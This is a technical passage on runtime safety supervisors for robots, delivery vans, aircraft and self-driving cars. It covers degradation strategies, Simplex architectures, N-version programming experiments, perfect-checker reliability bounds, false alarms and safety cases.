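The delivery robot is driving down a corridor at 1.0 m/s with two parcels, and it has the same brakes and delay as in the stopping-distance example. A pallet 1.2 metres ahead blocks part of the corridor. The main controller requests 1.5 m/s, and the supervisor refuses. The robot now has several possible responses, starting with the mildest:

1. **Retry.** The controller requests a lower speed, or waits and asks again. If the obstacle were a person crossing the corridor, this would probably be enough.
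2. **Do the same step another way.** The pallet doesn't move, so the executive layer requests a path through the gap beside it. The plan stays the same.
3. **Repair the plan.** The gap turns out to be too narrow. The planner replaces the route to the first room with a detour and keeps the rest of the plan.
4. **Replan.** The battery won't last for the detour and both deliveries. The planner makes a new plan from the robot's current position, which delivers one parcel and then returns to the charger.
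5. **Continue with reduced capability.** If the supervisor keeps refusing because a scanner has lost part of its range, a new route won't help. The robot works under a lower speed limit and accepts fewer jobs.
6. **Stop.** If no useful action passes the check, the robot stands still and calls an operator.

The milder responses are also faster, which matters because the robot is still moving. At 1.0 m/s it needs 0.70 metres to stop, so it has only half a second before the supervisor must brake. That is enough time for a retry, but not for a planner that takes five seconds. The robot will therefore often stop completely and set off again once it has a new plan, which delays the mission by only a few seconds.

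The planner also has to record why the supervisor refused. If a pallet is blocking a corridor but the planner's map still shows the corridor as clear, the planner may well produce the same route again. The record also has to expire, or the robot will keep avoiding the corridor long after somebody has moved the pallet.

### Slowing down or stopping

Suppose a worker spends the morning assembling parts 1.5 metres from a 6-metre stretch of the robot's route. The supervisor could forbid the robot to move while anyone is nearby, or limit its speed. Robohub's *safety concerns for collaborative robots* describes both among the modes that safety regulations prescribe for robots working with people. In the first, the robot stops when a person enters a scanned area and resumes when the person leaves. In the second, it slows down as a person approaches and may stop if the person gets too close.

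Under the stopping rule, the robot waits until lunch. If its speed is limited to 0.5 m/s instead, it passes the worker in 12 seconds, compared with 5 seconds at 1.2 m/s.

The limit makes the robot safer because it shortens the distance the robot must keep from the worker. If the worker might walk towards it at 1.0 m/s, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s has to keep 2.36 metres away, so it could not pass at that speed. At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs only 0.93 metres. The supervisor still has to stop the robot if the worker comes closer than that, so a speed limit can't replace the stop.

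A moving robot also depends on more working parts than a stationary one. The speed limit is safe only if the scanner detects the worker, the speed measurement is right and the brakes respond on time. A robot that has stopped on a level floor only has to stay there. If the scanner fails completely, no speed limit is low enough to be safe, so the robot has to stop.

Designers can also set a maximum stopping time or distance and calculate the speed limit from it. *Robot Limits*, a Universal Robots page for users of its robot arms, explains that limits on stopping time and stopping distance reduce the robot's permitted speed. If the delivery robot had to stop within one second of the command, its 0.2-second delay would leave 0.8 seconds for braking, limiting its speed to 0.8 m/s.

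### Safety modes

A single speed limit does not suit a robot that does several kinds of work, because a limit low enough for handling parts would make driving across the factory very slow. *Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes* (Guiochet, Powell, Baudin and colleagues, 2008) therefore lets the permitted behaviour change with the task.

Each *safety mode* belongs to one or more of the robot's functional modes, such as driving or handling. A *permissiveness vector* defines each safety mode by listing the allowed range of each important physical variable. The following invented example has two variables.

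| Safety mode | Speed of the base | Reach of the arm beyond the base |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0 to 1.5 m/s | 0 m |
| Handling | 0 to 0.1 m/s | 0 to 0.8 m |
| Manoeuvring | 0 to 0.1 m/s | 0 m |
| Standstill | 0 m/s | 0 m |

One mode is no more permissive than another if each of its ranges lies within the other's corresponding range. Manoeuvring is stricter than both travel and handling, but those two can't be ranked against each other because travel allows more speed and handling allows more reach. The order is therefore partial, and Guiochet and colleagues represent it as a directed graph without loops. A program uses this graph to build a model of the modes and their transitions, which an independent safety monitor can implement. Guiochet's team applied the method to a mobile robot with an arm that works alongside people in a factory.

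The robot can always switch from manoeuvring to travel, because travel allows every state that manoeuvring allows. Switching the other way can cause a violation. If the robot is driving at 1.2 m/s when the monitor switches to manoeuvring, it is 1.1 m/s over the new limit. Either the robot has to slow down before the new limits take effect, or the monitor has to treat the braking as part of the transition. To get from travel to handling, the robot can slow down, enter manoeuvring, then enter handling, and only then extend its arm.

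Because the safety modes follow the functional modes, the obvious trigger for changing safety mode is a change of task. For example, when the robot arrives at a workbench to pick up a part, the main controller requests handling mode. But the monitor is supposed to guard against faults in that same controller, so the request could be wrong. A wrong request does little harm in this example because each mode is fairly safe anywhere in the factory. If designers added a "fast travel" mode for empty halls, however, a faulty controller could request it in a crowded one, so the monitor would need its own evidence that the hall is empty before granting the request.

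Modes also give the supervisor an option between refusing one request and stopping the robot. After a sensor fault, it could switch the robot to a stricter mode in which some of the work can continue.

### The Simplex architecture

A strict safety bag leaves the main controller to find a better action. If the main controller has crashed or keeps requesting the same bad action, the machine ends up in its safe state and does no more work. The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced the *Simplex architecture*, which has a second controller for such cases.

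The *advanced controller* does the job well but is too complex to verify fully. The *baseline controller* performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A *decision module* monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller when the machine approaches an unsafe state. It uses the same test as for the safe set Ω, with the baseline controller as the fallback. On the delivery robot, the advanced controller might be a learned program that weaves between people at 1.3 m/s. The baseline controller could follow a painted line at 0.5 m/s and stop for anything in front of it. The robot would then still deliver its parcels, but late.

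Simplex gives better service than a fallback that only brakes, but it requires engineers to trust more software. Mehmood and colleagues (2022) point out that in the original design, both the baseline controller and the decision module belong to the *trusted computing base*, the part of the system that must be correct for the system to be safe.

The Black-Box Simplex Architecture is meant to guarantee safety even if neither controller is trustworthy. The baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands, for example the advanced controller's next command followed by a second of braking. The decision module checks where the sequence would take the robot. If the result is safe, the robot carries out the first command and the decision module stores the rest. If the next sequence fails the check, the robot continues with the stored one, which has already passed. A mistake in the baseline controller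 can then make the robot stop unnecessarily but can't make it crash. The drawback is a more complicated decision module, which has to predict the robot's movement correctly in every cycle.

Simplex usually switches according to an *envelope*, the set of states from which the backup controller can recover. The envelope is only right if the machine behaves as the designers assumed. If a wheel motor loses half its power, the robot may be outside its true envelope while the decision module still classifies its state as safe. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds an uncertainty monitor, a second switching rule based on the monitor's output, and a backup controller designed to tolerate faults. The paper shows that this combination can handle a class of software and physical failures, so the backup can take over before the robot's position or speed looks dangerous.

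### When the main controller may take over again

In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in control after the switch, as Smolka, Stoller and colleagues note in their paper on the Neural Simplex Architecture for learned controllers. This caution makes sense if the advanced controller has a programming fault, since the fault is still there. But one person stepping out of a doorway could then leave the delivery robot following the painted line at 0.5 m/s for the rest of the day.

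If the advanced controller regains control as soon as the state is back inside the envelope, the two controllers may keep taking over from each other. Designers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the baseline controller might take over when an obstacle is 0.7 metres away, but give control back only after the robot has had 2 metres of free space for three seconds. Meanwhile, the advanced controller should keep receiving sensor data so that it doesn't resume with an outdated picture of the corridor.

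Whether the robot should return to normal operation without help also depends on why it switched. It can do so if a person stepped into its way, but if the advanced controller crashed, somebody should at least restart it and check its output first. The decision module often can't distinguish these cases, so a simple counter is useful. For instance, if control has been taken from the advanced controller three times in ten minutes, it stays off until a technician has looked at it.

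In the Black-Box version, the advanced controller can continue if a new command sequence passes the check. This protects against a collision with the obstacle, but the robot may still keep switching between the two controllers.

### A dependability cage for a parcel van

In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) have a person decide whether to return to normal operation. They worked at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany on VanAssist, a project to build an electric delivery van that drives itself to the next stop while the postman delivers parcels on foot. The *dependability cage* is the van's onboard supervisor. It is "connected" because a remote safety driver in a control centre can monitor the van and take over.

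The cage checks two safety requirements. The first is that the van must not collide with a static obstacle. The cage uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a *clear zone* based on the braking path, and adds a constant margin to get a larger *focus zone*. It then searches both zones for obstacles with laser scanners (LiDAR). The second is that the van may drive only if its camera images are valid, so the cage measures the sharpness of each image and rejects those that are too blurred.

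The van has five driving modes. In fully autonomous mode, it drives without restrictions but needs a larger safe zone. In limited autonomous mode, it drives more slowly, with a smaller zone. The other modes are remote driving by the safety driver, driving by a person in the van, and emergency stop. If either requirement fails while the cage is on, the cage triggers the emergency stop, which only a safety driver can release.

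In the project's example journey, the road narrows, so its edges fall inside the van's safe zone and the cage stops the van. The remote driver looks at the situation and selects limited autonomous driving. The van then drives more slowly, which shortens its braking path, so the safe zone shrinks and fits through the gap. Without this mode, the van would remain stuck or the remote driver would have to steer it through.

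But the smaller zone comes partly from what Aniculaesei and colleagues call weakened safety criteria, so the remote driver shares responsibility in this mode. The cage can't select the mode by itself. They call its reactions "fail-operational", meaning that the system keeps operating after a failure, but they acknowledge that it responds to a static obstacle with an immediate, fail-safe emergency stop. They leave steering around the obstacle to future work. Graceful degradation therefore depends on the remote driver, who may be supervising several vans. If the connection drops after an emergency stop, the van can't continue until somebody reaches it.

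The researchers first tried the system on an indoor track with a model car (the paper gives its scale as both 1:8 and 1:10). They then tested parts of the journey with a full-size electric vehicle called PLUTO on a test track in Braunschweig. PLUTO drove towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h, and the team adjusted the safe zone and the detector until the cage always stopped the car at least one metre away. They also held a cloth in front of a camera to test the image check.

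False alarms were a problem on the full-size vehicle because its eight laser scanners produced a lot of noise, including points where there was no object. The team filtered out points by height and grouped the rest into objects. PLUTO could then drive several rounds without an unnecessary stop. However, the height filter did not always separate the road surface from relevant objects.

The trials seem to demonstrate feasibility, as Aniculaesei and colleagues conclude. But the team tuned the system during the same tests that produced the results, and the paper doesn't report the number of runs. On the test track, they used only static obstacles, although the example journey includes children running into the road after a ball, and they never ran the whole journey. The results are little help in estimating how often a van in a real city would stop needlessly, or how long it would then wait for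 the remote driver.

### Eleven guide robots at an exhibition

Stopping is less disruptive when a machine already spends much of its time standing still. Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues describe RoboX, a tour-guide robot, in *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*. It was built from scratch using the experience of a robotics laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The laboratory's spin-off, BlueBotics, produced eleven robots. They guided visitors at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition, from 15 May to 20 October 2002, according to *Autonomous Navigation and Security*.

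The robots operated for 13,000 hours and covered 3,000 kilometres. Each robot averaged more than seven hours of operation a day, and the average speed was about 0.2 km/h, including stops. Tomatis, Bouabdallah and colleagues required the platform to navigate reliably through crowds in unmodified surroundings and to be safe for people, objects and itself.

In a robot like this, engineers can contain a fault by matching the response to the function that failed. The robot can safely stay silent for a while if the program that talks to visitors crashes, but its wheels must stop at once if the obstacle avoidance crashes. This is more complex than sending the whole robot to its safe state for every fault, but it lets a tour continue when a loudspeaker breaks.

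The hours and kilometres show that autonomous robots could work in public for months, but judging how well faults were contained would require the number of failures, their causes and how often staff had to restart a robot. The setting was favourable for stopping, except that up to eleven robots shared 320 square metres with the visitors, about 29 square metres per robot, so one that stopped in the wrong place could easily block another.

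### When every request meets a refusal

A robot can be safe and still get stuck. In the simplest case, the controller repeats the same request after every refusal. Designers can limit the retries, after which the controller passes the problem to the planner. But the planner can get stuck too. If corridor A is blocked, it chooses corridor B, and if B is also blocked, it may go back to A because its record of the first refusal has expired. The robot then drives back and forth until its battery is empty. A limit on the total time for the task would catch this, whatever the cause.

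The safety rule can also trap the robot. Suppose the robot has stopped 5 centimetres from a wall, and its supervisor refuses any movement that starts less than 10 centimetres from an obstacle. The robot can't reverse, even though reversing would make it safer. A better rule would depend on the direction of movement and allow the robot to back away slowly if the space behind it is free. The problem is harder when two robots meet in a narrow corridor, because each may be inside the other's safety margin, and neither can move until one gets permission to reverse. The permissive rules from SMOF help with the first problem, but the second won't appear in a model of a single robot.

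A stuck robot can create new risks. Somebody has to walk up to it and push it away, perhaps on a busy factory floor. If this happens every day, staff may look for a way to switch the supervisor off.

### When it is too late to interrupt

Some actions are dangerous to leave half finished. For example, the delivery robot has to cross a forklift lane that is 3 metres wide. The robot is 1 metre long, so at 1.0 m/s it needs four seconds to clear the lane. The supervisor approves the crossing, but when the robot is halfway across, a box falls onto the far side. The supervisor stops the robot to avoid hitting the box, which leaves the robot standing in the path of the forklifts.

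The supervisor applied its obstacle rule correctly, but the rule counted stopping as safe everywhere. To keep the robot from stopping in the lane, the supervisor has to check the whole crossing before the robot enters. If forklifts drive at up to 3 m/s, the lane has to be clear for at least 12 metres in both directions, and the far side has to be free. The supervisor also needs a plan in case the far side becomes blocked during the crossing, such as reversing out of the lane, and has to allow time for it.

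The same applies to a robot arm lowering a heavy part or a car changing lanes. Refusing the action before it starts does little harm, but interrupting it halfway can be worse than letting it finish. The supervisor must therefore also check how far the action has progressed. For some actions, designers can define points at which an interruption is safe, such as before the arm lifts the part and after it puts the part down.

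### Cars on motorways and aircraft

A car that brakes to a standstill in a motorway lane is in the path of fast traffic. The levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body, reflect this danger. Aniculaesei and colleagues explain that a Level 3 system can still rely on a driver who is ready to take over. From Level 4, the car itself must be able to reach a safe state, for instance by pulling over.

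Pulling over takes time and working equipment. A car braking from 100 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 14 seconds and 193 metres to stop. During that time it has to steer along the road and detect other vehicles, and it may have to change lanes. If the supervisor intervened because the perception system had failed, the car needs a second perception system that is good enough for those 14 seconds. A safety bag that can only refuse requests is of little use here, because someone or something still has to request the right actions.

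An aircraft needs its fallback for much longer. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a design by Costello and Xu for naval aviation, in which a monitor receives the aircraft's current and projected states. If the aircraft would leave the envelope in which autonomous behaviour is permitted, the monitor switches the guidance to deterministic behaviour, so the aircraft keeps flying in a way that engineers can predict.

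The fallback still has to end with a landing, so the supervisor's safe set has to include fuel as well as position and speed. If the nearest suitable runway is 20 minutes away and the designers want a 10-minute reserve, the supervisor has to refuse any request that would take the aircraft further from that runway once it has 30 minutes of fuel left, even if everything on board is working.

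## How independent and how trustworthy must the supervisor be?

A supervisor is useful only if it still works when the main controller fails. If the delivery robot's controller and supervisor share one laser scanner and dirt covers part of it, the controller may plan a path through a person and the supervisor may approve it, because neither detects the person. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several parts fail together.

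### What the two parts can share

The following table lists what a supervisor and a main controller may have in common.

| Shared item | Common failure it allows | How designers can separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both programs ignore a hazard that the specification omits | Derive the supervisor's rules from a hazard analysis |
| Programmers | The same misunderstanding ends up in both programs | Use separate teams |
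| Software, such as an operating system | One bug crashes both programs | Use different languages, libraries and systems |
| Computer | The controller takes up so much processor time that the supervisor's check comes too late | Use a second computer |
| Sensors | Both programs act on the same wrong distance | Add a sensor of a different type |
| Power supply | Both programs stop while the robot is still rolling | Add a second supply |
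| Motors and brakes | The supervisor's command to stop has no effect | Add a second brake |

Designers can't completely separate the supervisor from the controller it checks, because both act on the same machine, but they can make some shared parts fail safely. For example, if the brakes close when the power goes off, a power failure stops the robot.

The software that processes sensor readings is easy to overlook. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) mentions a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm in the program that removed false spikes from readings of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Airbus uses diverse software in its flight control systems, but this program had no diverse backup.

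### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separate teams help only if they make different mistakes. The case for N-version programming assumes they do. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program produced 241 results for every input.

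Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests did not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

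Even when two programs came from different universities, their failures could overlap almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those inputs, although it failed on only 936 overall. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification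 for these faults. They concluded that about half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs.

Later theoretical work, summarised by Littlewood and Rushby, explains that programs written by separate teams can have dependent failures because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. But both fail together on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 input in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

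The experiment covered one task, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

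If a system has to be extremely reliable, designers also can't establish by testing that their own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. For the most critical functions of an aircraft, the target is at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports, but this does not make the versions fail independently.

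### Why a checker is more than another version

All 27 programs had to calculate the same results, so an input that was hard for one was often hard for others. A safety bag has a different task from the system it supervises, so an input that is hard for that system is not necessarily hard for the bag. For example, a cluttered room is difficult for a robot's path planner because it contains many possible routes, but the stopping-distance check still needs only a speed and a distance.

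This advantage disappears if the checker has to solve the same difficult subproblem as the controller. A launch checker that tested for straight lines could well have contained the same geometrical mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment included no checkers, so it can't show how much a different specification helps.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check properties from the safety argument for the whole system rather than the requirements of one component, because the mistake is often in those requirements. In their example, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong towards London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped over Europe. The tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge had issued correct commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault in the computer kept the commands from getting there. A monitor that compared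 the commands with the computer's requirements would have found nothing wrong, but one that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm early in the flight.

### A checker that may be perfect

A checker can also be simple enough that engineers have good reason to believe it contains no dangerous fault. Littlewood became interested in this possibility in the early 1990s while working on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the target was at most one failure per 1,000 *demands*, situations where the reactor must shut down. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down by itself.

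Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail on any demand, however long it operates. Let *p* be the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. If the main channel works, the system is safe. If it fails but the simple channel is perfect, the system is still safe. The only dangerous case is a failure of the main channel combined with an imperfect simple channel. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst for this case, that an imperfect channel always fails when the main one does. The result is

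probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p × q.

With p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

This multiplication is valid because the simple channel's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The channel either contains a dangerous fault or it doesn't. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs isn't valid, because a demand that makes one fail is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

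The 1 in 100 is therefore the probability that the checker is faulty, not its failure rate. Engineers who know only that a checker fails on 1 demand in 100 can't use the formula. The result is an average over what the engineers consider possible. On these figures, there is a 99% chance that the two channels will never fail together and a 1% chance that the checker is faulty, in which case the system could be no better than the main channel alone, with one failure per 1,000 demands.

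The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state without the other.
- The definition of a dangerous failure is right. A checker that perfectly enforces the wrong rule does not count as perfect.
- The channels share almost no equipment. The formula also leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers have to add separately.
- The assessors' doubts about the two channels are unrelated. If the main channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, assessors may reasonably start to doubt the checker as well.

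Because the last two assumptions rarely hold completely, Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the probability of a cause that defeats both channels. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which is also the recommended limit for such claims in the British civil nuclear industry. The total in the example then rises to about 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced both *p* and *q* to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 1 in 100,000 because of *C*.

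A similar formula applies to a supervisor that continuously monitors a controller, with rates per hour instead of probabilities per demand. As an invented example, suppose the controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, the chance that the supervisor is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, and a faulty shared sensor causes both to fail once in a million hours. Multiplying the first two figures gives one accident in 10 million hours from faults in the two programs, so the sensor causes ten times as many accidents as they do. Any remaining money is therefore better spent on a second sensor than on further proofs about the supervisor.

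The value of q is the weak point in practice. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple channel after thorough formal verification, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. If final testing reveals a single fault, the channel can no longer be claimed perfect and has to be replaced. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the argument to a channel that is only nearly perfect.

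### Interventions that were not needed

A supervisor can also act when there is no danger. This error is easy to underestimate because the supervisor has so many chances to make it. If it checks ten times a second and wrongly stops the robot once in a million checks, the robot stops for no reason about every 28 hours.

For a robot on an empty factory floor, this is a nuisance. It becomes a hazard when the intervention takes away something the people or the machine need at that moment, as with the robot that stopped in the forklift lane. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate that the designers of a monitor had considered physically implausible. The monitor therefore treated the accurate readings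 as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset.

The monitor did what its requirements specified, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the incident. A plausibility check is also most likely to go wrong in extreme situations, when a pilot most needs the instruments. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, and that a more fault-tolerant data connection would have been better.

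Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the supervisor acts, but the supervisor may then miss real danger. The A340 that ran short of fuel had a second device that independently measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this rule was meant to prevent false alarms. It suppressed a real one, and the investigators recommended letting the second device trigger the warning in all cases.

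Waiting for more evidence also takes time. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory tests of a self-driving golf cart on rollers. The cart's distance measurements varied so much between camera frames that it sometimes judged an object at a constant, safe distance to be too close. A single brake signal then forced it to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The proposed solution was to brake only after several brake signals in a row. In the stopping-distance example, a supervisor that checked every 0.1 seconds and waited for three signals would react 0.2 seconds later, so it would need a larger safety margin in exchange for fewer false alarms.

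The golf cart's safety monitor, which used LiDAR to cover the camera's blind spot, also sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there. Even after the team moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, the data showed that the cart stopped much later than it should have.

### Safe-ROS, a supervisor with a proof

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a supervisor for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting a robot's programs. These packages work with estimates and occasionally produce unsafe movements. The supervisor enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

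The supervisor's main part is an *agent*, a program that stores beliefs and acts on them according to explicit rules. When the LiDAR reports a distance below 5 centimetres, another program gives the agent the belief "too close". The agent's only rule is to request a stop and then add the belief "stopped". An interceptor between the navigation software and the motors normally forwards every speed command, but sends a speed of zero after a stop request.

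Benjumea and colleagues proved a property of each part. For the agent, they used a model checker to show that whenever it believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. This is much weaker than the requirement. "Eventually" sets no time limit, because the model checker can't express one. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" after its own request, without measuring the speed, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. In addition, the printed code for the model checker's simulated surroundings supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". Unless the full program supplies that belief somewhere else, the property is true only because the agent never believes it is too close.

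A proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, shows that the interceptor sends zero speed if somebody has requested a stop and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. The proof applies to a model of the interceptor's logic, while the robot runs a separate Python program.

In a simulated nuclear store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The supervisor stopped the robot so often that the team changed the navigation settings, and the supervisor still had to intervene several times after that. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. These tests show that the parts work together on a real robot, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs or the stopping distances, and the team left fault injection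 to future work.

The supervisor was also far from independent. It shared the robot, the LiDAR, the computer and some ROS packages with the navigation software. The supervising agent ran outside ROS and in a different programming language, which protects against some software faults. But if the LiDAR missed a barrel, neither the supervisor nor the navigation software would react, and if the computer crashed, both would stop working. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and want the final version to have separate computers and redundant sensors.

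They also acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job. They chose an agent because they want later versions to handle more complex responses, such as driving the robot back to a door. That would be more useful than stopping beside a radioactive container, but it would require a larger supervisor with its own reliable information about the robot's location, and it would be harder to argue that such a supervisor is perfect.

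### Arguing that the supervisor is good enough

A proof, a series of tests and a wiring diagram each support a different part of the claim that a supervisor makes a machine safe. Engineers combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. One is for a safety monitor in an autonomous system with at least one machine-learning component.

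The templates start with a broad claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Every step needs a *side claim*, which explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

For example, the broad claim about the nuclear robot might be that it keeps a safe distance from obstacles. Engineers can't test this until they replace it with a precise requirement, such as braking when an obstacle is 5 centimetres away. The side claim is that a robot which meets this requirement keeps a safe distance. With the brakes and delay from the stopping-distance example, the robot can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving at less than about 0.17 m/s. At higher speeds the side claim is false, whatever engineers prove about the agent.

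The monitor template divides the supervisor into three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. It also covers recovery actions. In the delivery robot, the environmental guard could check that the floor is dry and that the robot is inside the building it was designed for. The health guard could check that the scanner and computer are working, and the behaviour guard could apply the stopping-distance rule, as a safety bag does. The side claim is that the three guards together are sufficient.

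To test such a claim, Bloomfield and colleagues look for *defeaters*, reasons why it might not hold. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the robot hit a box. An *undercutting* defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the fact that all the tests took place in good light. The engineers record each defeater in the safety case and answer it with further claims and evidence.

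Suppose a reviewer objects that a child lying on the floor would be below the scanner's beam. All three guards would report normal conditions. The designers could respond by adding a lower scanner and testing it with child-sized objects. The supervisor would then need a rule for the new readings, and the reviewer could ask whether the two scanners share a power supply.

After the designers have answered the known defeaters, how much confidence remains is mostly a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for calculating it are a research topic, and they expect that engineers will often just decide that the remaining doubts are no longer significant. The method lets a regulator or another engineer see these decisions and possibly disagree with them, but it can't reveal a defeater that nobody has thought of.

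## Where does a safety bag fall short with learned perception and language models?

In an interlocking, a track circuit detects when a section is occupied, and the safety channel uses that signal without having to recognise a train. A self-driving car has no such detector for pedestrians. It has to infer that one is ahead from camera images and laser reflections, usually with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of hand-written rules.

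Basing the safety rules on raw sensor data instead doesn't solve the problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to both but can't tell them apart, so the car would have to stop for everything. A camera image contains enough information to distinguish them, but no simple rule about pixels can do it. The supervisor therefore has to rely on the network's output, which may be wrong.

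### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot have three necessary properties at once. It should be *verifiable*, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively. It should be *tolerant*, intervening only when the requested action would be a safety risk. And it should be *sensitive*, keeping the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions rather than merely making some collisions less severe.

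A monitor can easily be verifiable and sensitive if it never lets the car move, or verifiable and tolerant if it never intervenes. But a monitor that is both sensitive and tolerant needs sophisticated perception of its own to distinguish real dangers from harmless objects.

In snow, for example, some of a LiDAR scanner's laser beams hit snowflakes. A simple monitor could count the reflections from within the car's stopping distance and brake if they exceed a set share of the total. Suppose heavy snow causes 8% of all reflections and a motorcycle on a clear day causes 5%. A threshold of 3% would make the car brake for snow, but raising it to 10% to prevent this would let the car hit the motorcycle. A program that recognises snowflakes would help, but it would bring back the complexity that the designers wanted to keep out of the monitor.

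The Simplex architecture has the same problem, because it provides a simple substitute only for the controller. Jackson and colleagues mention the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. In a car, perception is more complicated and error-prone than control, and an error in perceiving the road would reach both controllers.

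The argument is informal, and its strength depends on where the vehicle drives. A shuttle moving at walking pace on a fenced lane could brake for every snowflake with few consequences, but needless braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

### Emergency braking and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, gives up sensitivity to make false alarms rarer. It uses radar to detect when the car in front is so close that braking is essential, and by then it may be too late to avoid a collision. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows at 8 m/s² needs 62 metres to stop. If the system waits until a stationary car is 40 metres away, the moving car still hits it at about 68 km/h. The slower impact may save lives, but the system hasn't kept the car safe.

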